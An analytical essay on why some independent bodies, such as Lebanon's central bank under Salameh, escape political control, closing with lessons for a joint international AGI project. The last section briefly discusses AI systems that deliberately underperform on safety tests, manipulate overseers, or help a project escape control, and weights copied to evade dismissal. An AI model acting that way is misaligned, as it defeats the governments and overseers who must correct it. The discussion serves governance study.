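Mass protests began in October 2019, and within weeks the banks had cut customers off from their savings. Total private deposits were about $169 billion, roughly three times the previous year's national output. The lira eventually lost up to 98% of its value. In December 2021 the government put the losses of the whole financial system at about $69 billion. The World Bank later used a figure of more than $72 billion, over three times the national output of 2021. It has ranked the crisis among the worst in modern times, according to Naharnet's *Preliminary audit report slams central bank and Salameh*.

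### The forensic audit

The government hired Alvarez & Marsal in September 2020 to look for misuse of the bank's money. The firm quit that November, after the bank had refused for several months to hand over documents, according to Central Banking's *Forensic auditors walk out of Lebanese central bank*. The government's failure to inspect its own central bank is the clearest evidence of escaped control in the Lebanese case.

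Parliament suspended bank secrecy the next month, and the auditors later returned. Their preliminary report, dated 7 August 2023, is 332 pages long and covers 2015 to 2020, according to L'Orient Today. Salameh had left office a week earlier. Like the bank, the finance ministry resisted disclosure. Gaspard writes that it refused to publish the report until a court ruled against it.

The report's main findings, besides the false picture in the accounts, were these:

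- The governor exercised "largely un-scrutinized authority", and the bank had no proper record of the reasoning behind its financial engineering.
- The $111 million from the consulting account was evidence of "illegitimate commissions", paid in amounts and to destinations that the governor set. The recipients whom the auditors could name included people and companies in the media.
- Forry Associates, a company for which the governor's brother Raja signed, received $333 million in commissions between 2002 and 2015.
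- Cheques worth $99 million went into the governor's own accounts at the bank over six years in which his salary there came to $1.5 million. The auditors could not establish where the cheques came from.

The auditors also tried to estimate the cost of the financial engineering. LBCI, a Lebanese broadcaster, reported their total as $76 billion, of which the bank accepted $56 billion. Gaspard gives about $60 billion. Exchange rates seem to explain most of the gap between $76 billion and $60 billion. Gaspard converted the costs for 2020 at the market rate, and at the official rate they would be nearly four times as large.

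These findings come from an auditor, not a court. The bank refused to let the firm interview its staff and leaders, and it left written questions unanswered. The audit may therefore have missed further payments, and also innocent explanations for some of the payments it found.

### Salameh's defence

Salameh denies wrongdoing and attributes his wealth to private investments and his career at Merrill Lynch. He has called himself a "scapegoat" for the economic collapse, according to Naharnet's *Judiciary postpones hearing of ailing Salameh* (2026). In a televised speech in April 2020, he argued that the central bank had financed the state but had not spent the money. On this view, governments ran the deficits and the bank kept the country going while politicians put off reform.

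Gaspard rejects this claim as it applies to dollars. Between 2009 and 2019 the bank transferred $13 billion to the government. But at the bank's request, the finance ministry also issued $17.5 billion of dollar bonds, which the bank could sell to raise dollars for itself. So the government supplied the bank with a net $4.5 billion. He calculates that without these exchanges the state would have owed $5–6 billion in dollars in September 2019 instead of $31 billion.

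Gaspard's calculation relies partly on unpublished ministry documents. It also leaves out lira, although the bank held large amounts of the government's lira debt, and public spending adds to the demand for dollars in a country that imports most of what it consumes. By the end of 2019 public debt was around 170% of national output. In 2022 the World Bank compared Lebanon's public finances since 1993 to a Ponzi scheme and blamed the political leadership as a whole. Gaspard blames the government's budgets for the fall of the lira. He attributes the collapse of the banks mainly to the financial engineering, but also faults the government for failing to supervise. He assigns it roughly 40% of the responsibility for the banking losses, the same share he assigns to the commercial banks.

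Salameh is therefore right that he did not cause the crisis alone. But government deficits don't explain why the bank reported zero results for twenty years. If it was lending to a state that could not repay, accurate accounts would have been the best way to force politicians to face the problem.

### The criminal cases in late 2026

No court appears to have convicted Salameh. Lebanese authorities arrested him in September 2024 and released him on bail a year later, but several cases have moved forward since.

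On 10 August 2026 a Lebanese judge indicted Riad Salameh, the former central bank governor, on new accusations that include embezzlement and illicit enrichment (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Lebanon Indicts Ex-central Bank Governor Salameh over New Alleged Financial Crimes*, 2026). The judge also indicted Samir Hanna, a former head of Bank Audi (The National, *Lebanese judge hits new charges on former bank chief Riad Salameh*, 2026).

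The case over the payments to Forry has moved slowly. Naharnet's *Riad Salameh's hearing postponed* (2026) reports that the court put off a hearing in July because Salameh had sued the presiding judge. On 5 November another judge issued a warrant against him in the same case (Libnanews, *Affaire Forry*, 2026). A further warrant followed on 19 November in the V-Invest case, but a higher panel in Beirut has annulled it. Libnanews' *Dossier V-Invest* (2026) notes that the annulment does not end that investigation or confirm that he will leave detention.

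The central bank is now one of its former governor's accusers. Politicians took twenty months to agree on a permanent successor, Karim Souaid, who has filed a complaint against him. The bank says it was the victim of an embezzlement of several hundred million euros. It has also rehired Alvarez & Marsal to examine what it spent after the crisis began, according to an article carried by Kataeb, a political party's website. Souaid has thus opened records that ministers had not managed to open from outside the bank.

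French prosecutors have been investigating since 2021. In June 2026 they announced charges of money laundering and criminal conspiracy against HSBC's Swiss subsidiary, which held Forry's account and had to deposit €80 million against possible penalties (Naharnet's *France charges HSBC in Riad Salameh case* (2026)). In November French judges confirmed large seizures of money and property (Boursorama's *L'enquête sur les "biens mal acquis" libanais visant Riad Salamé* (2026)). Rose and Prentis expect the case to take years to reach trial (*France orders seizure of $40m in assets owned by ex-Lebanese bank chief* (2026)).

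### The Bank of Italy before and after 2005

Italy's rule on its central bank governor's tenure was weaker than Lebanon's: the governor had no fixed term, and only the bank's own board could start a dismissal. Antonio Fazio, who took office in the same year as Salameh, was still governor in 2005, when a Dutch bank and an Italian bank competed to buy Banca Antonveneta. The governor had to approve such takeovers. Prosecutors had tapped the phone of the Italian bidder's chief executive, and that summer newspapers printed a late-night call in which Fazio told him that approval had just come through.

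The government wanted Fazio to go but had no power to remove him. The finance minister, Domenico Siniscalco, resigned in September in protest at the deadlock. Fazio resigned in December under growing pressure from the criminal investigation. A court later convicted him of market rigging.

Italy's prosecutors and press forced out the central bank's governor in about five months, although the bank's charter gave ministers no means to remove him. Lebanon's code allowed ministers to dismiss a governor for serious fault or to let his term lapse every six years.

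Within days of Fazio's resignation, the Italian parliament limited the governor to a six-year term, renewable once, and transferred many of the powers the governor had held alone to a small directorate that decides by majority. The same term limit would have ended Salameh's tenure in 2005, a decade before the financial engineering. The majority rule would probably have changed little at the Banque du Liban, where a council could already outvote him.

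## Which features separate accountable independence from escaped control

Lebanese ministers had several legal ways to check their central bank's governor, and none of them worked. The Bundesbank was not required to report to parliament, yet governments defeated it on large questions. Legal wording alone therefore does not explain control. A feature separates the two groups only if the accountable bodies have it and the escaped ones lack it.

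Whether a body is accountably independent or has escaped control depends on what happened when its political masters seriously tried to get their way. Helmut Kohl extended the mark to East Germany against the Bundesbank's advice. Congress took about $19 billion of the Fed's surplus to help pay for roads. After James Coyne resigned, the next governor of the Bank of Canada accepted that the government had the last word. In Britain, the Treasury still sets the central bank's target every year.

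By contrast, Roosevelt could not remove Moses, the Navy could not retire Rickover, Nixon did not dare dismiss Hoover, and Lebanon's government could not get its central bank to give auditors the documents they needed. The ECB is the least certain case. It obeyed the court that let fraud investigators in, but nobody knows what would happen if the euro states jointly tried to change its course, because they never have.

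| Body | Who sets the goal? | Who appoints and removes the leaders? | Who controls the money? | Who can inspect? | Who can overrule? | Who can change the charter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesbank | Parliament, without a figure | Federal and state governments, usually for 8 years | Own earnings; profits go to the government | Ministers attend meetings; no duty to report to parliament | Nobody on interest rates | Parliament, by simple majority |
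| Federal Reserve | Congress, without figures | President and Senate, for 14 years, removal for cause; regional banks choose their own presidents | Own earnings; profits go to the Treasury | Congress and its auditors, except on monetary policy | Nobody | Congress, by ordinary law |
| European Central Bank | Treaty, without a figure | National leaders jointly, for 8 years; each state appoints its own governor | Own earnings; profits go to the national central banks | Parliament, fraud investigators, auditors within limits | Nobody, though judges can annul unlawful acts | All 27 states, for the main articles |
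| Bank of England | Treasury, every year | Government | Own income; banknote profits go to the Treasury | Parliament; state auditors, except on the merits of policy | Treasury, in extreme circumstances | Parliament, by ordinary law |
| Bank of Canada | Government and bank together | Bank's directors, with cabinet approval, for 7 years | Own earnings; profits go to the government | Parliament; auditors whom the cabinet appoints | Finance minister, in a published directive | Parliament, by ordinary law |
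| Triborough under Moses | State law lists projects; the authority chooses | Mayor, for 6 years, removal only on charges | Keeps its tolls and borrows against them | Hardly anyone | Nobody, where a bond contract applies | Legislature, within its promises to lenders |
| Banque du Liban under Salameh | The bank, in practice | Cabinet, for 6 years, without limit | Own earnings; reported result of zero | Several officials in law, but the accounts stayed unpublished | Finance minister, if a decision is unlawful | Parliament, by ordinary law |
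| Naval reactors under Rickover | Navy and Congress | Two departments; 2-year appointments from 1964 | Congress, every year | Congress; safety bodies, in part | His superiors, rarely in practice | No single charter |
| FBI under Hoover | His superiors and Congress, in law | Attorney general, at any time | Congress, every year | His superiors, in law, but he kept his own files | His superiors, rarely in practice | Congress, by ordinary law |

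### Features that occur on both sides

Five features that people often blame for a loss of control, or recommend as a cure for it, turn up in both groups.

| Feature | An accountable body that had it | An escaped body that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Long fixed terms | Federal Reserve, 14 years | Triborough and the Banque du Liban, 6 years |
| Its own income | All five accountable central banks | Triborough and the Banque du Liban |
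| Legal independence | All five accountable central banks | Triborough and the Banque du Liban |
| Regular reporting | Federal Reserve, twice a year | Naval reactors, in Rickover's testimony to Congress |
| A superior who may overrule it | Bank of Canada | FBI |

Long terms are, if anything, more typical of the accountable bodies. Moses, Salameh, Rickover and Hoover lasted for decades because politicians kept renewing their appointments or left them in place. A firm cap on total service would have removed all four, however long each term was. Rickover and Hoover also show that a yearly budget vote does not guarantee control, since both asked Congress for money every year and usually had supporters there.

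Reporting also fails the test, because whoever writes a report decides what goes into it. Rickover was the main source of what legislators knew about his programme, so his testimony strengthened his position. Overseers therefore gain much less from being sent reports than from having the right to inspect the work themselves.

### Features that might separate the groups

Founders often hope to control a body by giving it a narrow task whose results anyone can measure, but visible success can protect its leaders from questions about cost. This happened at Lebanon's central bank, Triborough and the Navy's reactor program. The bank's task in practice was to keep the lira fixed to the dollar, which it did for two decades. Triborough's bridges opened on time, and the Navy's reactors ran without a reported accident. Politicians could see these results, but they could not see the bank's losses or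 Triborough's surplus, and they could not judge which reactor designs Rickover had been right to reject. The Fed's assets grew enormously after 2008, but it published a summary of them every week.

Tasks don't stay narrow either. Pohoață, Diaconașu and Negru (2023), in *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile*, argue that central banks keep adding "sub-objectives" until they act as their own masters. Their polemic makes this charge against every independent central bank, so it cannot explain why some stayed under control. Both Triborough and the accountable Fed took on new work, in each case partly because a legislature approved it.

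Whether a body hands over its surplus separates the two groups better. The accountable central banks pass on profits to governments or, in the ECB's case, to the national central banks that own it. Triborough kept its surplus and built more bridges with it. The Banque du Liban reported a result of zero for twenty years, so on paper it had nothing to hand over. This feature can't explain the cases of Rickover and Hoover, who had no surplus. Handing over profits also has a drawback, because a government that receives them, or must cover losses, may prefer not to look closely at how the body makes them. Lebanon's finance ministers were in that position.

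Inspection by people whom the body did not choose is the feature that best separates accountable independence from escaped control. Congress's auditors can examine most of the Fed's work, Canada's cabinet appoints its central bank's auditors, and EU fraud investigators can enter the ECB. The Bundesbank is a partial exception, since it had no obligations to parliament, but government ministers could sit in on its council's discussions. Among the cases of escaped control, Triborough's records were closed, Hoover kept sensitive files in his own office, and Rickover picked every member of the boards that inspected nuclear ships. By law, the Banque du Liban had inspectors, including a government commissioner, so the legal right to inspect is a poor test on its own. A better test is whether an outsider has ever obtained something that the body wanted to keep. This happened at the ECB within five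 years of its founding, but at the Banque du Liban only after a financial collapse and an act of parliament.

A body also seems easier to control if its leader can be replaced without stopping the work. Karl Blessing took over from Wilhelm Vocke at the Bundesbank and followed much the same policy. By contrast, Rickover's superiors feared that his engineers would leave with him, and Lebanon's prime minister thought it too dangerous to change the central bank governor in a crisis. This argument risks being circular, because it is easy to call a leader irreplaceable once nobody has managed to replace them.

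It is better to look for evidence available before anyone attempts a dismissal, such as whether several people know the work and whether the leader ever loses a vote. Mervyn King lost votes at the Bank of England, and Karl Klasen lost one at the Bundesbank. Moses dominated his board, and auditors found Salameh's council largely ineffective. Hoover fits this pattern less well because others could run the bureau without him.

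The masters' power to amend the charter does not separate accountable independence from escaped control, though it would seem to be the strongest safeguard. The ECB's charter is by far the hardest to change, yet the bank has stayed within the law as the courts interpret it. Lebanon's parliament could have rewritten its central bank's charter by an ordinary law at any time in Salameh's thirty years. It helped to open the bank's books by suspending bank secrecy in December 2020, a step it could have taken at any earlier time. The law itself stood in the legislature's way only at Triborough. Elsewhere, legislators did not know enough to act or did not want to.

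### Whether written rules predict behaviour

Economists have compared far more central banks on a narrower question, whether a bank's legal design predicts inflation. The answer matters for any charter because it is the best available measure of how much written rules affect what an independent body later does.

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. Political control made little visible difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so independence seemed to have no economic downside.

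Debelle and Fischer found that recessions in industrial countries tended to cost more where central banks were more independent. In their figures, Germany gave up output worth about 3.6% of a year's GDP for each point by which it reduced inflation between 1981 and 1986. The United States, whose central bank was less strict, gave up about 1.8% per point between 1980 and 1984. Debelle and Fischer thought that a bank that need not explain itself to elected politicians may become too strict, so they wanted the Bundesbank to be more accountable. A body can thus do harm by pursuing its assigned goal too hard, even if its masters still control it.

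Cukierman and colleagues scored the legal independence of central banks on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 1980s, they gave West Germany 0.69, the United States 0.48, Canada 0.45, Lebanon 0.40 and Britain 0.27. Lebanon's law, under which Salameh later worked, scored higher than Britain's. The link between higher scores and lower inflation in industrial countries came almost entirely from rules that limited lending to the government. Rules about the governor's appointment, the bank's objectives and who wins a policy dispute made no significant contribution.

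Debelle and Fischer found a similar pattern in seventeen industrial countries. Inflation was lower where the bank had instrument independence, which they measured by its right to refuse to finance the government and to set its own lending rate. It was also lower where the law required the bank to aim for monetary stability. Rules on appointments and on relations with the government had no clear effect. Berger and de Haan cite later work by de Haan that split Cukierman's index into its components and found only instrument independence significantly related to inflation.

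Debelle's *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* reports that the link with instrument independence survived when Ed Balls and two co-authors added twenty years of data. According to the Institute of Economic Affairs, a think tank, Balls and his co-authors found no support for giving central banks control over objectives and personnel. *Central Bank Independence Revisited*, by Balls, Howat and Stansbury, recommends that politicians remain accountable for both. If the paper is right, elected governments can keep the power to set goals and choose leaders without losing the main benefit of delegation.

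The turnover of governors was the better guide in developing countries, probably because a governor who expects to last only a year will do what ministers want. But governors also lose their jobs because of inflation. Cukierman and colleagues found that high inflation in one decade predicted more turnover in the next, and that high turnover predicted more inflation. They also warn that a governor may last a long time by being obedient. No governor left Lebanon's central bank, the Banque du Liban, between 1993 and 2023, so on turnover alone it would look like one of the most independent in the world. In a sense it was, but turnover can be low either because ministers respect a central bank or because they have stopped checking it.

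The most serious objection to all this work is that something else may produce both independent central banks and low inflation. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, proposes that banks and other financial firms, which lose from inflation, lobby for an independent central bank and then defend it. He scored countries on four conditions that should make this lobby effective:

- banks may also deal in securities or insurance, so the industry has common interests;
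- somebody other than the central bank supervises them, so they have no quarrel with it;
- the country is a federation, which gives organised national groups more access;
- the legislature has few parties, so lobbyists need to persuade fewer leaders.

Countries with higher scores had more independent central banks and less inflation. Once Posen took the scores into account, legal independence no longer predicted inflation.

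| Source | Sample | Difference compared | Associated difference in inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cukierman and colleagues | Industrial countries, 79 observations, each one country in one decade | Germany's legal score instead of Britain's | About 2.5 points a year lower |
| Cukierman and colleagues | Developing countries, 135 observations | A higher legal score | None detectable |
| Cukierman and colleagues | The same developing countries | A new governor every two years instead of every five | About 21% a year instead of 10% |
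| Debelle and Fischer | 17 industrial countries | One more point on their scale of instrument independence | About 1 point lower, with a standard error of 0.55 |
| Posen | 17 OECD countries, 68 observations | A financial lobby stronger by one standard deviation | 1.3 points a year lower |

Posen repeated the exercise with 32 countries, fifteen of them in Asia and Latin America, and found similar but weaker results. However, Berger and de Haan cite a 1995 study in which his scores predicted independence only on Cukierman's index, whereas Posen reports that they also predicted it on three other indexes. The scores are also indirect, since federalism may affect a central bank in ways unrelated to bankers. Even so, his argument fits the gold dispute of 1997, which the Bundesbank won because members of parliament would not vote against it, although the law allowed them to.

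Posen's argument also helps explain the Lebanese case. He expects banks that have adapted to high inflation to support it. Lebanese banks had instead adapted to very high interest on their dollars, and they backed the governor who paid it. In both cases, the central bank's most powerful allies have a stake in the policy that an outsider ought to question.

The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* adds that studies of this kind may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation, and that legal clauses are hard to turn into numbers. New comparisons are also difficult because few central banks now lack operational independence. According to a Bank of England speech published by the BIS, an organisation owned by central banks, 80–90% have it.

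Studying one bank over time avoids some of these problems. For *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) collected records of personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. A meeting need not involve pressure, so Drechsel used Richard Nixon's well-documented campaign for easier money from the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to identify which changes in contact reflected pressure. An earlier version, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel 2024), estimates that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by more than 8%. A summary published by CEPR, a network of economists, describes this rise as permanent and reports no clear effect on output.

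The estimate's size depends heavily on one president, so it deserves some caution. But Nixon's pressure on Burns worked without a change in the law, even though Burns had the same statutory protection from dismissal that Lisa Cook relied on fifty years later. This agrees with the evidence that the rules on appointment and removal predict rather little by themselves.

### What nine chosen bodies cannot prove

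Inflation statistics are not direct evidence about Triborough or the FBI, so the test of each feature still rests on only nine bodies. If ten features had nothing to do with control, and a coin toss decided which bodies had each one, there would still be a chance of about 18% that at least one feature matched the split in at least eight of the nine bodies. The match for outside inspection could be such a coincidence.

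The country and the kind of work may also help explain why some bodies stayed accountable and others escaped control. All the accountable bodies are central banks in rich democracies, and none of the escaped ones is. Rich democracies have courts and newspapers that uncover wrongdoing, as Italy's did when they brought down Antonio Fazio despite a charter that protected him. But the country can't be the whole explanation, since Moses, Rickover and Hoover all worked in the United States. Central banking may be easier to control than building bridges or designing reactors, because an interest rate affects everyone who borrows, whereas a construction contract can reward one politician's friend. The cases can't show how much of the difference comes from the kind of work and how much from the rules.

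Changes within a single body are more informative, because much else stays the same. When New York took over Triborough in 1968, the tolls, the bond contracts and the power to refinance remained. The state changed who sat on the board and where the surplus went, and elected officials regained influence. The state made these two changes at once, so their effects are hard to separate. The naval reactor programme kept its unusual dual structure and most of its engineers after 1982. The main change was a fixed date for choosing a new director, and later directors did not stay for decades.

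Some features probably work only together. A power to amend the charter is useless to legislators who don't know that anything is wrong, and an inspector's report changes little if the people who read it are afraid to act. *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies* (Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti, 2001) found that 26 former socialist countries had given their new central banks more legal independence, on average, than rich countries had in the 1980s. During the early stages of economic liberalisation, this independence was unrelated to inflation. Apparently, a good statute could do little until the surrounding institutions existed.

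The bodies that escaped control are best described as having both strong outside support and knowledge that their masters lacked. Moses had the support of contractors and kept his books closed; Salameh had the commercial banks and hidden losses; Rickover had Congress and a technical staff nobody could check; and Hoover had police chiefs and his files. The Bundesbank had more public support than any of them, but ministers sat in its meetings and the public could judge its record on prices. Popular support may therefore be harmless, or even useful, as long as outsiders can see enough to know when to withdraw it. This explanation comes from the same cases it explains, so it needs testing on others.

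### Early signs of escape

A government that tries to dismiss a leader and fails has already lost control. In these cases, several signs of that loss seem to have been visible earlier.

- **The body extends its own life.** In 1937, the year after its first bridge opened, Triborough replaced its whole debt with a larger one and took on a second bridge.
- **It stops publishing something ordinary.** The Banque du Liban dropped its profit and loss statement in 2002, seventeen years before Lebanese savers lost access to their money.
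- **Its leader collects other posts.** Moses eventually held twelve at once.
- **Possible successors disappear.** Rickover got rid of subordinates as soon as they began to look like heirs.
- **It does favours for people its overseers depend on.** Hoover's FBI did so for local police forces, which had influence in Congress.
- **Overseers learn about important work from somebody else.** The public found out about the FBI's secret programme against political groups when activists stole its files in 1971.

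None of these signs proves that a body has escaped. Congress discovered only in 1993 that the Fed had kept transcripts of its meetings since the 1970s, and the ECB fought in court to keep fraud investigators out. Nobody has counted how often bodies that remain under control do such things, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. An overseer can learn more by asking for a document and seeing how the body responds. The ECB promised to change its rules within three weeks of losing its case, whereas Lebanon's auditors waited several months for the central bank's records and then gave up.

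## How far the comparison holds for a joint AI project, and what existing drafts provide

Only central banks stayed accountable in these cases, and a joint AI project would do very different work. Before copying a central bank's charter, the project's founders would need to decide whether it should be independent at all. Paul Tucker, a former central banker, has worked out general tests for that decision.

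Two published proposals concern projects to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, includes a draft treaty for a project that several states own and the United States leads. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out safeguards for a project that the US government runs alone.

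### Tucker's seven conditions

In his lecture slides *Unelected Power* (2018), Tucker calls an agency independent only if it controls its own instruments, its leaders have job security and it does not need a yearly vote on its budget. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that the need for expertise can't justify this much independence, because experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. So if AI is too technical for ministers, they need good advisers but not necessarily an independent project.

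Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the full list of seven conditions from his book. A joint AI project would meet some of them much more fully than others.

1. Lawmakers can specify the goal. A central bank can aim for 2% inflation, and anyone can check the result. Forethought's draft treaty asks for "safe, secure and beneficial AGI". An outsider could find out whether somebody had stolen the system, but not whether it was helping people to live "more flourishing lives".
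2. Society's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost. Hardly anyone campaigns for high inflation. A disaster caused by AI would be a major cost, but people disagree about how likely one is and whether anybody should build AGI.
3. Governments have trouble committing themselves to a settled policy. An AI project fits this condition well. Its members could promise to stop if a system proved dangerous, then carry on because a rival was close behind. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic, an AI company, allowed itself to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.
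4. The instruments work, and experts outside the agency can judge how it uses them. Economists have studied interest rates for decades. Safety tests for AI are much less reliable, partly because a system may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. A single project might also hire most of the people able to check it.
5. The agency does not make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power. This is the worst fit, because somebody would have to decide who may use AGI, who profits from it and which values it follows. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) even considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.
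6. The legislature can oversee the agency. A joint project would have several legislatures behind it, and much of its work would be secret. Tucker criticises bank supervision on similar grounds. Supervisors can't publish what they know about a bank, so nobody can hold them to account until it fails.
7. Public esteem can bind officials to the goal. A central banker's reputation suffers when prices rise. Researchers on a secret project would get little public credit for stopping a dangerous experiment, and probably a great deal for building the first AGI.

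By these tests, governments should not give a joint AI project as much freedom as a central bank. Its failure to meet the fifth condition seems enough by itself to rule this out. Failing one of the others might not be enough, since Money and Banking supports the Fed's independence even though it finds that the Fed only partly meets the conditions.

The third condition does justify some independence, but for a narrower job. The members would be tempted to continue when they had promised to stop, which is a reason to protect the people who can stop the project, but not the people who build the system, from pressure by the members. A small body that decided only whether a system was safe enough to continue would not have to choose who benefits from AGI, and governments could set its standard in advance.

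Nuclear regulation has standards of this kind. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, designers of American reactors must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an advanced AI system, which weakens the case even for the narrow body. That body would have to rely heavily on judgement, which its critics could always call political.

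Tucker's rules for agencies with more than one mission also support a separate checker. He says each mission should have its own committee, and most members of a committee should sit on no other. Members should have equal votes and long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to fill a committee with allies. He accepts an override if the statute states it openly and politicians use it in public.

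### Speed, and a product that is itself a source of power

A central bank that sets the wrong interest rate can change it at its next meeting, but an AI project might not be able to correct a mistake. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a "hard takeoff", in which a system improves itself far beyond human ability within hours or minutes. She calls this speculative but thinks nobody has thoroughly refuted it. Even if the same change took several months, a yearly report or a fixed date for replacing the director would come too late to be much of a check.

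She would therefore let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, the long computation that produces an AI system, but keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people. This reverses the usual direction of control in the earlier cases, where the masters had to learn of a problem before they could act. It also creates a risk of sabotage, which she accepts because a false alarm would normally stop the run for about an hour before somebody senior reviewed it.

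The AI system that the project builds could also help the project escape control. Robert Moses had contracts to hand out, while an AI project could use its system to draft its reports to governments, look for weaknesses in their computer networks or advise the officials who oversee the project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the person who carries out a stop order to have no contact with the system while on duty, in case the system has learned to manipulate people.

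A trained system also consists of numbers, called model weights, which people can copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the system. A dismissed central bank governor can't take the currency away, but a dismissed project leader might keep a copy of the weights, and so might a government that had seized a data centre. Dismissals, budget cuts and even repeal of the charter would then achieve much less.

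Of the seven cases, Hyman Rickover's reactor programme is the most like an AI project in its work, which was secret and hard for all but a few outsiders to judge. But Rickover answered to one country. Only the European Central Bank answers to several member states, and its work is far easier to observe.

### Escape by the staff and capture by a member

Joint control can fail in two ways. The project's managers and researchers could stop taking direction from any of the members, as Moses and Riad Salameh did with their governments. Or the strongest member could take over the project, leaving the others to help pay for it without any say.

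A rule that prevents capture can make escape more likely, and vice versa. Governments need to be able to dismiss the leaders and cut off the money quickly to prevent escape, but no single government should be able to do either if capture is to be prevented too. Only the ECB can start proceedings to remove a member of its board, which protects the board from France or Germany but would help little if the whole board stopped obeying the law. Letting the largest shareholder dismiss an AI project's director would help prevent escape but make it easier for that shareholder to capture the project.

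Inspection involves less conflict, since one member's right to inspect the work doesn't reduce another's. But it weakens security, because every additional inspector could leak the weights.

The seven cases provide much more evidence about escape than about capture. The best evidence on capture comes from attempts, such as Helmut Schmidt's threat to the Bundesbank and Donald Trump's effort to remove Lisa Cook. An AI project's staff might also side with its strongest member. If an American company did the work in American data centres, its managers could help Washington take over the project without defying their own government.

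### The "Intelsat for AGI" draft

Forethought models its plan on Intelsat, which the US, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia set up in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. The AI project would have nine founders: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries and large companies could join later.

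The members would pay one or more AI companies to develop AGI. Outside the project, they could train a system with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations only if the project approved and could verify that the system could not meaningfully automate AI research.

The plan has two parts, a main proposal and a treaty text in an appendix, and they don't quite match.

| Question | Main proposal | Treaty text |
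|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The founders, in general words | The treaty, in general words; two-thirds of votes to constrain the values the AI follows |
| Who appoints and removes the leaders? | Countries with more than 1% of the investment sit on a board of governors; no rule on executives | No rule, though choosing the company takes two-thirds of votes |
| Who controls the money? | Members invest and earn returns in proportion to their equity; no special rule on the budget | The same |
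| Who can inspect? | No rule | No rule for the project itself |
| Who can overrule? | Major decisions need two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of the founders, who also have kill switches | Major decisions need two-thirds of votes |
| Who can change the charter? | No rule | Two-thirds of votes |

Votes are proportional to equity. The US gets 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15%. The plan reserves 10% for countries "in good standing", meaning mainly those that do not train frontier systems without permission. Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23% in stages. But companies get no votes, and every non-voting share increases the US share of the votes.

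| Who holds the 23%, and whether the reserved 10% votes | Equity with votes | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all 23%, and the 10% votes | 100 | 52% |
| Companies buy all 23%, and the 10% votes | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies buy 12 points and countries 11, and the 10% does not vote | 78 | 66.7% |
| Companies buy all 23%, and the 10% does not vote | 67 | 77.6% |

The US reaches two-thirds on its own once the voting equity falls to 78 points, because 52/78 is exactly two-thirds. For this to happen, companies would have to buy 22 of the 23 points if the reserved shares vote, or 12 if they don't. The draft is unclear about whether the reserved shares vote and doesn't settle what happens to votes on unsold shares. If unsold shares carry no votes, the US would begin with more than two-thirds.

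As a second safeguard, the main proposal also requires six of the nine founders to agree to any major decision, so the US would need the support of five other founders however many votes it held. The treaty text omits this rule and counts amendments to the treaty as major decisions. A US government with 67.5% of the votes could therefore rewrite the treaty on its own, including the voting rules.

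This is probably an oversight. Under the main proposal, the US is expected to have 52% of the votes, and Forethought warns that the specifics are almost certainly wrong. A sentence or two could fix the gap, but it is still a useful warning to drafters. Non-voting shares for companies and a two-thirds rule look harmless separately, but together they could remove the allies' veto. Two clauses in Triborough's statute combined in a similar way to let the authority postpone its own dissolution.

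The list of major decisions is a more serious weakness. It covers the choice of company, when to deploy a system, when to release its weights and whom to exclude from membership, but not appointing or dismissing the project's leaders, approving its budget or auditing it. A simple majority decides everything else, and the US has one even when every share is voted. The US could therefore choose the director and the auditor, or decide to have no auditor. In the earlier cases, the best sign of accountability was inspection by people whom the body did not choose, but here the member most able to capture the project would control inspection.

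Forethought deliberately limits the list. Its series proposes that the US run the project day to day and that the other countries have real influence over only a few decisions. This makes the US more likely to agree and lets the project act faster. Both are good reasons, but neither requires leaving out audit, since an audit need not delay a decision.

The original Intelsat gave the allies more say. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the US began with 60.1% of the votes but needed 12.5 more points from other members for fourteen kinds of important decision, including the budget and contracts. For some of them, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that many, so the European states could delay those decisions but not block them forever. The US always needed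 some allied support.

The main proposal's technical measures do more to guard against capture. Half of the data centres would be outside the US, and leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could combine the parts. Of these measures, the treaty text includes only the location of the data centres.

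The kill switches also need a rule for how many founders must agree to use one. If any founder could act alone, each of the nine governments could hold up the project to win a concession, but if founders had to act together, a few reluctant governments could prevent a shutdown.

The draft does less to prevent escape. Members could presumably replace the company with a two-thirds vote, but they might find that nobody else could run the work, a fear that protected Rickover. COMSAT, a private company created under American law, managed Intelsat from the start, and the members took over only gradually between 1973 and 1979.

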